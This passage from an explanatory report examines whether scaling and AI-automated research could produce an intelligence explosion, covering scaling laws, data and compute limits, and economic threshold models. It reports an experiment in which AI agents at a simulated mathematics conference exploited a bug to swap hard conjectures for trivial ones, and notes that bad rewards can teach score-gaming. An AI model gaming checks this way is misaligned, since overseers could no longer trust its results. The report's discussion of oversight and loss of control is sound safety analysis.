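Even so, reasoning models and reinforcement learning appear to have sped up progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The timing roughly matches the rise of these methods. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

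OpenAI is the clearest case because it kept pretraining much the same while changing the later training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model GPT-4o, and that later training alone drove 18 months of gains. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that how OpenAI measured the error may explain part of the curve's shape, but Zvi doubts this.

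Ord draws a less favourable conclusion from the same history in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, arguing that pretraining had made little progress in scale since GPT-4 and that AI companies played this down while they promoted reinforcement learning. A drawback of reinforcement learning is that a pass or fail mark may be the only feedback on an attempt of 10,000 tokens, whereas during pretraining a model gets a correction for every token.

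Reinforcement learning can keep improving a model for a long time, though each gain takes more compute than the last. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports long-lasting "log-linear" improvement, which means that multiplying compute by the same factor adds about the same amount to the score each time. If going from one unit of compute to ten adds eight points on a test, going from ten to a hundred adds about another eight. The model also saves compute through better design, using only 35 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token.

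### Whether lower error means greater ability

Scaling laws for language models predict a model's error in guessing the next word, but people would want a superintelligence for other abilities. Critics can therefore accept these predictions and still deny that scaling leads to superintelligence.

Supporters first reply that models have gained new abilities as their error fell. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki compares the company's models on text they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning steps. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI measured these errors on its own computer code, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's.

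A model's average error can fall only slightly even when its ability improves a lot. For example, an invoice of 500 tokens might end with a total two tokens long. A model can predict most of the invoice from the usual layout, but it has to add up the prices to predict the total. If it learns to add, and its probability for each of the last two tokens rises from 1% to nearly 100%, its average error on the invoice falls by only about 0.02. Although the model can now work out the total, this fall is smaller than any step in the table of compute above.

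The opposite also happens, because ability can rise while the error stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that pretraining error does not depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家 lists Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining error | Capability score |
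|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest error of the four, but o1 and o3 were much more capable. Likewise, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same error but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Pretraining error is therefore a poor measure of a finished system. Scaling may still be enough, since reinforcement learning also turns compute into ability, but nobody can predict the date of ASI from an error curve. OpenAI does not know how low the error can go. It expects the error to fall more slowly as it nears that minimum, and each small reduction to bring a larger leap in intelligence.

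The uncertainty also matters for safety, because a developer could forecast a model's error quite accurately and still be surprised to find that the model could break into well-defended computers. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at an error of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Pachocki proposes common limits on pretraining error that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. One weakness of this plan is that, on Kaplan's figures, a limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways.

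### Running out of human text

Under the scaling law, larger models need more data, and people write new text much more slowly than AI companies expand their training. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with wide uncertainty. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

Hoffmann's results allow a rough estimate of how large a model that stock could support. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, which is 270 times the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, or about four years of growth at fourfold a year. By Hoffmann's formula, the model's avoidable error would be about 0.05, a fifth of Chinchilla's. Developers may run short of text sooner,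 because they often train a smaller model on extra text to make it cheaper to use.

Expectations about the supply of data have changed. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Ilya Sutskever, while chief scientist of OpenAI, called the data situation "still quite good" and thought that images and other media could add more. Genewein and colleagues agree that video and other media would extend the supply, but doubt that people can produce any of it fast enough.

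Models can generate more training text, but careless use of it can make the next model worse. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease. If a model that has learned this rate writes 1,000 new documents, there is about a 37% chance that none will mention the disease. A successor trained only on those documents would then have no information about it, and other rare facts would disappear the same way. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models largely avoid this decline if developers keep the original human data and add the generated data to it.

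Avoiding decay is easier than getting a model to produce data that can improve it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, shows how a model can do this. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search explored where they led, often finding a better one. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest the better move straight away, which made the next search stronger. Developers can do something similar with language models by spending extra computation on a problem, keeping the answers that pass a check and training the model on them. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

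In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that models can produce unlimited text, but outside confirmation that a text is true is scarce. They suggest training agents in commercial marketplaces, where results can be checked by whether a payment clears or a shipment arrives. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs such marketplaces, and they present the idea as a hypothesis with experiments that could refute it.

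The objection from data is therefore weakest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of answers a day. Scaling might produce a system far better than any mathematician or programmer at their work well before it produces one that meets the ASI standard for virtually every task.

### Power, chips and money

Computing for AI has grown quickly partly because chip factories could switch production to AI, which they can do only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. The chip industry already made close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and AI companies could draw on that capacity.

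Investors gave Anthropic $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest such offering in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But an annual budget of that size that grew 2.5-fold each year would reach about $7.9 trillion after five years, roughly a fifteenth of current annual world output. Investors could hardly sustain that unless AI were already earning money on a similar scale.

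Electricity sets a similar limit. If the work chips do per watt grows 1.5-fold each year, matching their improvement per dollar, and total computing grows 3.75-fold each year, power use grows 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a group of data centres that uses one gigawatt today would need about 98 gigawatts in five years, around a fifth of average US electricity use. Genewein and colleagues add that chips in very large clusters spend a growing share of their time moving data, so a company may get less than it expects from each new chip.

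Defenders of scaling can accept that spending will slow down. If investment stayed flat, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, or about 1,800 times in five years instead of 180,000. This estimate is probably too high, because algorithmic research also depends on growing compute. Alternatively, Genewein and colleagues think that returns from today's AI systems could fund larger ones, though they consider those returns hard to estimate.

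Developers may also choose to slow down. UA.News reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. Such a short delay has little effect on scaling, but it can give safety teams time to fix known problems before the next model exists.

### A million human-level systems at once

Scaling could lead to ASI even if individual systems never became much more intelligent than people. Once developers have one human-level system, they can copy it with everything it has learned and run the copies faster than any person thinks. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of such systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would fall short of ASI. For them, the main question is whether scaling can continue long enough to make this affordable.

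A million copies of an AI working at ten times human speed would do 10 million person-years of work in a year. The standard for ASI described earlier involves beating 20,000 experts who put in a total of 200,000 person-years, which is one-fiftieth of that raw amount.

However, more hours of work do not guarantee the skill a task requires. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median person, and a million people who cannot follow a proof could not do a mathematician's work. The argument holds only if the copies have expert ability or can acquire it. This gap may be smaller than it seems, because the first AGI will probably already be superhuman at many tasks, but abilities missing from one copy could be missing from all of them.

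Coordination is the other difficulty. In most projects some steps have to wait for others. If these steps make up 5% of the work, ten workers finish about 7 times as fast as one, a hundred finish about 17 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish more than 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. On such a project 20,000 human experts would already be very close to the limit, so a million copies working at human speed would be almost no faster.

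Making the copies faster helps much more here than adding more of them. Copies that think ten times as fast also get through the steps that have to happen in order ten times as fast, which raises the limit from 20 to 200. But if half of those steps consist of waiting for a chemical reaction or a clinical trial, the limit is only about 36. The argument from many copies is therefore strongest for purely intellectual work and weaker where progress depends on physical experiments.

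Communication also takes effort. A thousand agents form almost half a million pairs, far too many for every agent to keep up with all the others. Human organisations deal with this by having managers pass on summaries, which lose detail. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee and do without most layers of management. But if a million agents each wrote a 1,000-token report every hour, the chief executive would have to read a billion tokens an hour. Copies of the chief executive could share the reading, but they would then have to agree on what to do.

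Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but if they are copies that always err together, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Genewein and colleagues write that today's groups of agents often gain from dividing up the work but gain much less from real specialisation. The researchers consider it an open question how much more a group of similar models can do than one of them alone.

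Small chances of failure compound over a long project. Ding and Wang calculate that a chain of six steps succeeds only 53% of the time if each step works 90% of the time. If an agent notices every failure and can retry each step once, the chance of finishing rises to about 94%, provided that the second try is independent of the first. However, checking and retrying take time, and an agent will not retry a failed step if it does not notice the failure.

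Agents may also undermine the checks. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats. A larger group would have produced more false proofs and more agents objecting to them, but not necessarily more real mathematics.

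A collective of human-level systems could thus reach ASI sooner on some tasks than on others, most likely where the work divides easily and a computer can check the results. Searching software for security flaws is a good example, since each agent can examine a different program and test whether its attack works. Such a collective could cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks long before it outperformed human experts at everything else.

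## The view that self-improving AI will cause an explosion

A company with AI systems as capable as expert researchers could use those systems to do AI research. People who expect an intelligence explosion think this would start a loop in which better AI does better research and so produces better AI. Progress would then no longer depend on how many researchers the company could hire. Scaling is one way to build the first system capable of such research, but the argument applies equally to a system built another way.

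### Good's argument

The argument comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that most writers date to 1965. Its first sentence reads, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wanted people to build one, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the central passage in full in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). It has four steps:

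1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The definition and the remark about design are hard to dispute. If people built the machine, it is also plausible that it could design a better one, since it would be a better designer than they were. But this claim could be false if their design was already close to the best possible, leaving even a better designer little room to improve it.

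The argument depends on its last step, which the passage does not defend. An explosion would require a long series of machines, each a worthwhile improvement on the one that designed it, and the improvements could not take longer and longer to make. Good also compared the machine with a single person, "however clever", whereas thousands of people develop today's leading models.

### Solomonoff's community of machines

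The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff dealt with the problem of numbers by imagining a whole community of artificial computer scientists. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years with the existing community. Twice as many researchers would achieve the next doubling in two years. Let n be the size of the community, people and machines together, and x the computing power per dollar, with both equal to 1 at the start:

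dn/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = kn

R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The constant k is 0.1733, which gives the four-year doubling when n stays at 1. Combining the equations gives:

dn/dt = R + k(n² − 1)/2

Because of the square, doubling a large community makes it grow about four times as fast. Solomonoff calculated that n would become infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the time until n becomes infinite less than five times as long.

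Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would give an R of 0.1 and an explosion about eleven years later. He thought research capacity would very likely grow a hundredfold within those eleven years. He did not expect it to become literally infinite, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer apply.

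This model depends on the assumption that twice as many researchers always improve computing twice as fast, however advanced it already is. Solomonoff admitted that past improvement had depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and that expecting more of them indefinitely was a matter of faith. The model still predicts an explosion if progress becomes somewhat harder. But if each doubling of computing power per dollar took twice as much research as the one before, the same equations would lead to ordinary exponential growth, and if difficulty rose faster than that, growth would slow down.

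### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers separated the claims that earlier versions had run together. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises, each with the qualification that no disaster or deliberate choice gets in the way:

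1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to copy in software. He also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, intelligent engineers should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but the premise needs much less defending now.

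The second premise holds if people build the first AI with an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, as Chalmers noted, because getting better at it would not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain perfectly might not be extendible either. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and the record of scaling supports Chalmers on this point.

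The third premise repeats Good's last step. Chalmers identified the assumption behind it, which he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total increase never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

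Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process itself, but still found the thesis plausible. As evidence, he argued that Alan Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. That is one case, and Turing was building on other people's mathematics. Chalmers also conceded that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so it needs a scale that fits what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

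He therefore gave a second version that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. This version shows that programming ability could explode with little effect on anything else, a possibility obscured in the original argument.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines, would choose not to continue improving AI. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

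### Replacing the human researchers

Newer versions of the argument start from the work AI companies do. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, imagine systems that automate the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to building and testing new models. They argue that this could start a runaway loop of software improvements even without more chips, through better network designs, training methods, data and tools around the model. Relying on software would make the loop faster, because a company can install new software much sooner than anyone can build a chip factory.

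The loop seems so powerful because an AI can be copied. Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and running the model takes about two, so the computers that trained it could generate about 90 trillion tokens in the same time. If a researcher's thinking came to ten tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year, those tokens would equal 1.25 million years of one researcher's work. Converting thought into tokens is guesswork, but even if the estimate is ten times too high, the artificial workforce would be far larger than the few thousand people who now develop frontier models.

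The modern case depends on the premise that this workforce, with a limited supply of chips for its experiments, would find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. Economists have built increasingly detailed models of whether this would happen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces these models back to a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and to Tom Davidson's 2023 report on how quickly AI might take off, an early formal model based on computing power. In April 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues published a more general theory, in which progress in one technology contributes to progress in others and economic growth pays for more research.

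### Who takes the prospect seriously

Chalmers complained in 2010 that academics had largely ignored the subject. In September 2026, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warned about it. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

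They warn that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less, and in one of their scenarios a year's advances take only weeks. Humans might then have little or no oversight of the research and could permanently lose control of superintelligent systems. A small lead could also give one company or state a decisive advantage. They ask governments to place auditors inside the leading AI companies, to require reports on how much research AI does, and to prepare ways of limiting the speed of progress or stopping dangerous experiments. As Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, they also call an explosion far from certain, because of limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. They want early action because, once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

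Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has similarly said that people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Clark's newsletter describes a statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People in the industry know the systems well but also have commercial reasons to portray them as powerful. However, asking for government auditors and a limit on the speed of AI development seems an unlikely way to promote their products.

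Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports on an interview study with 25 experts. Twenty-three thought that an explosion could follow once AI systems do the research, and 20 saw this as a serious and pressing danger. Researchers at the leading companies were more inclined to believe in explosive growth than academics were. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at AI research for internal use, out of public view. Thinking an explosion possible does not mean expecting one, however, and 25 interviews cannot establish what the whole field thinks. Opinion was also divided at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Some observers expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others regard AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

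### Three kinds of growth

One equation captures most of the disagreement over diminishing returns. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that the pace of improvement depends only on A:

dA/dt = cA^p

The left side is how fast A rises, and c sets the general pace. The exponent p describes how strongly existing progress affects new progress, since doubling A multiplies the pace by 2^p. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^(p−1), which behaves in one of three ways:

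- If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If p is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially.
- If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A becomes infinite at a finite date.

If A starts at 1, c is 1 and p is 1.5, dividing both sides by A^1.5 and integrating gives t = 2 − 2/√A, or A = 1/(1 − t/2)². The denominator reaches zero at t = 2, so A becomes infinite after two years if t is measured in years.

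| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

The difference is much smaller when p is close to 1. With the same starting values, a thousandfold improvement takes about ten years if p is 0.9, about seven if p is 1 and about five if p is 1.1. Whether p is slightly above or below 1 therefore determines whether progress eventually runs away, but not whether the next few years will be hard to manage.

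### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In practice p has several parts, which Cunningham and colleagues separate using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser raises a harvest by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3.

Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. The direct effect is that researchers can build on what they already have, but have also used up the easiest ideas. In traditional industries this effect has been well below 1. The other route runs through AI capability. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find more efficient algorithms. The strength of that loop is the product of its two elasticities. AI progress accelerates by itself, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed, if:

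direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

The whole left side plays the part of p in the simpler equation. The numbers in the following example are invented, and the two cases differ only in how much capable AI helps with discovery:

| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Efficiency's effect on capability | 2 | 2 |
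| Capability's effect on discovery | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Strength of the loop | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Time for the first three doublings of efficiency (months) | 12, 13.8, 15.8 | 12, 10.4, 9.1 |
| Time for ten doublings | about 20 years | just under 6 years |

AI improves AI in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the right-hand column. The condition also makes Chalmers's proportionality thesis measurable. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, the real loop was still too weak in September 2026, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

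### Growth spurts

An acceleration can start and then stall, because the elasticities may change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely, since AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million. One process accounts for $99 million, and AI is good at making it cheaper. The other costs $1 million, and AI cannot improve it. Each time AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the total falls:

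| Improvement in the first process | Total cost | Gain from the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | |
| 10 times | $10.9 million | 9.2 times |
| 100 times | $1.99 million | 5.5 times |
| 1,000 times | $1.10 million | 1.8 times |
| 10,000 times | $1.01 million | 1.1 times |

While the expensive process accounts for most of the cost of training, AI's improvements to it make training cheaper by almost as much, and the savings can fund still better AI. Once that process costs almost nothing, improving it further saves little. The overall gain can never exceed a hundredfold unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

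A spurt can also end because an algorithm nears its limit. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip use 50% of its capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new network architectures. A company that saw rapid gains in the first kind of work could easily mistake a spurt for the start of an explosion. A spurt could still be dangerous, because a hundredfold fall in the cost of training would let many more people train powerful models.

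### When revenue buys more chips

The argument so far assumes a fixed supply of chips. In reality, more capable AI brings in more money, and companies spend it on chips and data for larger training runs, which produce still more capable models. This loop can run even if AI does no research.

Return to the case below the threshold, where the direct effect was 0.4 and the research loop was also 0.4. The direct effect falls 0.6 short of 1, and the research loop provides two thirds of that, or 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues add the contributions of money to this figure, and self-sustaining acceleration again requires a total above 1. Suppose that 1% more capability raises a company's budget by 0.1%, and that the company spends all of the increase on chips:

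- Training chips raise capability directly. If 1% more of them adds 2% to capability, the contribution is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.
- Other chips run experiments and AI researchers. If 1% more of them adds 0.5% to the pace of discovery, the contribution is 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 / 0.6, or about 0.17. The 2 is efficiency's effect on capability, and the 0.6 is the same shortfall as before.

The total is 0.67 + 0.2 + 0.17, or just over 1. Research and money would together sustain an acceleration, though neither would alone. So showing that the research loop is too weak by itself does not rule one out.

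The money loop is slower, however, because chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Investors also pay for much of the current expansion because they expect future revenue, and those expectations can change before any revenue arrives.

### A reproduction number for AI research

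Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for the average number of people that one infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

R = χa/σ

Here *a* is the amount by which more capable AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of this gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next generation of models, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75, and the effect of each improvement fades over successive generations. Raising χ to 0.8 would bring R to 1.2, so a company could cross the threshold by making better use of what its AI finds, even if the AI itself were no better.

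Burtsev simulates progress on a scale from 0, today's capability, to 1, the limit of the current research approach, with AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. Both χ and σ rise along the way. When a is 3, R starts at 0.75, climbs to about 1.06 at a capability of 0.2 and is back near its starting value by AGI. Other values of a give very different histories:

| Value of a | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
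|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The figure of 24 years loosely follows expert surveys, and Burtsev chose the other values to illustrate the model, so these are not forecasts. In the model, feedback brings ASI forward by about 22 years when a is 0.5, even though R never reaches 1. The interval between AGI and ASI also depends far more on feedback than the date of AGI does, so a forecaster who is nearly right about AGI could be badly wrong about how soon ASI would follow.

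The threshold is closely related to the one in Cunningham and colleagues. If capability in Burtsev's model stands for the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, R equals the strength of the research loop divided by the shortfall in the direct effect. The two invented cases above then have reproduction numbers of 0.67 (0.4/0.6) and 1.33 (0.8/0.6).

Burtsev also accounts for the time an improvement takes to produce a better research system. If R is 1.5 and a development cycle lasts six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research the company does. More money and chips can speed up progress without changing R, so a steep rise in benchmark scores does not prove that the loop has become self-amplifying. A worse problem for safety is that a loop that has only just crossed the threshold looks much like ordinary progress, so outsiders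 watching the scores might get no early warning.

The threshold can also apply to a group of companies. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.2 from each of the other two through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. The number for the whole group is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is above the threshold even though each laboratory alone is below it. In Burtsev's simulations, an open network of this kind passed from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories, despite putting 20% less effort into research.

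### Why full automation does not guarantee an explosion

Self-sustaining acceleration depends on how strongly research responds to better AI, not on how much of the research humans do. Good's conclusion therefore does not follow just because AI does all the research. A company could replace every researcher with AI, so that each generation designed the next without human help, and still have a total of 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 15% longer than the last.

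Automated researchers may also run short of chips. Most need them for experiments, so a million researchers sharing a fixed supply might spend much of their time waiting for results. Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic progress, A. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising A from 10 to a million adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

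An explosion could also be narrow. AI might become extraordinarily good at optimising algorithms, writing software and proving theorems, where computers can check the results, while its practical judgement improves slowly. Self-improvement would continue, because it needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Such an AI would fall short of ASI but could still do great damage, for example through cyberattacks.

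None of this rules out the rapid change described in the warning of September 2026, partly because "explosion" has two meanings. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Under GovAI's definition, years of progress fit into months or less, which doesn't require crossing a threshold. If automation made research ten times as fast and held it there, the next ten years of progress would take one year, whether p was 0.5 or 1.5. Progress might slow down afterwards, but governments and safety researchers would have lost nine of the ten years they expected to have to prepare.

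## The view that diminishing returns will prevent an explosion

AI could become superhuman and keep helping to improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion. People who expect this usually accept that a feedback loop exists but think it is too weak, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepted for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and disputed only the assumptions about growth. Later events have weakened some of their arguments but not others.

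### Intelligence and the ability to improve it

Walsh concluded that faster chips alone would not make a machine more intelligent, just as a dog that thought much faster would still not play chess. Reasoning models have weakened this argument, because they solve harder problems when given more time. But extra effort does not always make up for missing ability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the usual economic models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

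Walsh also allowed that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point for rapid growth, but he saw no reason why it should be the human level, since humans are one part of a range that runs from cockroaches upwards. This argument still holds, because the threshold in the economic models of an explosion depends on how strongly research responds to better AI, and AI could match people without crossing it.

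Walsh put more weight on the difference between doing a task well and getting better at learning. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but speech recognisers had done nothing to improve deep learning, and people had found every better algorithm. AI systems now find some too. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, has found algorithms that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. The question now is how large such gains can become.

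Thorstad raises a related objection to Chalmers's example of Turing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. The example also comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about later growth.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad thinks sustained, accelerating growth is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 showed that if the acceleration continued, the population would become infinite in 2026. The actual population this year is a little over 8 billion, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

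The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model of an explosion makes an even bolder assumption. In it, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom supported the assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, assuming that the effort behind it had stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort had risen enormously.

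The burden of proof on those who predict an explosion is lighter than it was in 2024, since METR now credits AI with most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. Thorstad disputes that such an effect would persist while AI improved by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that it would. But much smaller gains could be dangerous, and Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

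### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. After adjusting for inflation, pharmaceutical companies got more than forty approved drugs from every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. AI systems doing research would avoid one cause of this decline, because they would not need years to master what others already know, but the easiest discoveries would still run out.

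The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured diminishing returns to research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. For semiconductors, they used the growth rate of Moore's law and measured effort by dividing companies' research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives an equivalent number of researchers. From 1971 to 2014, growth stayed at about one doubling every two years while research effort rose eighteenfold, so productivity fell by half about every ten years.

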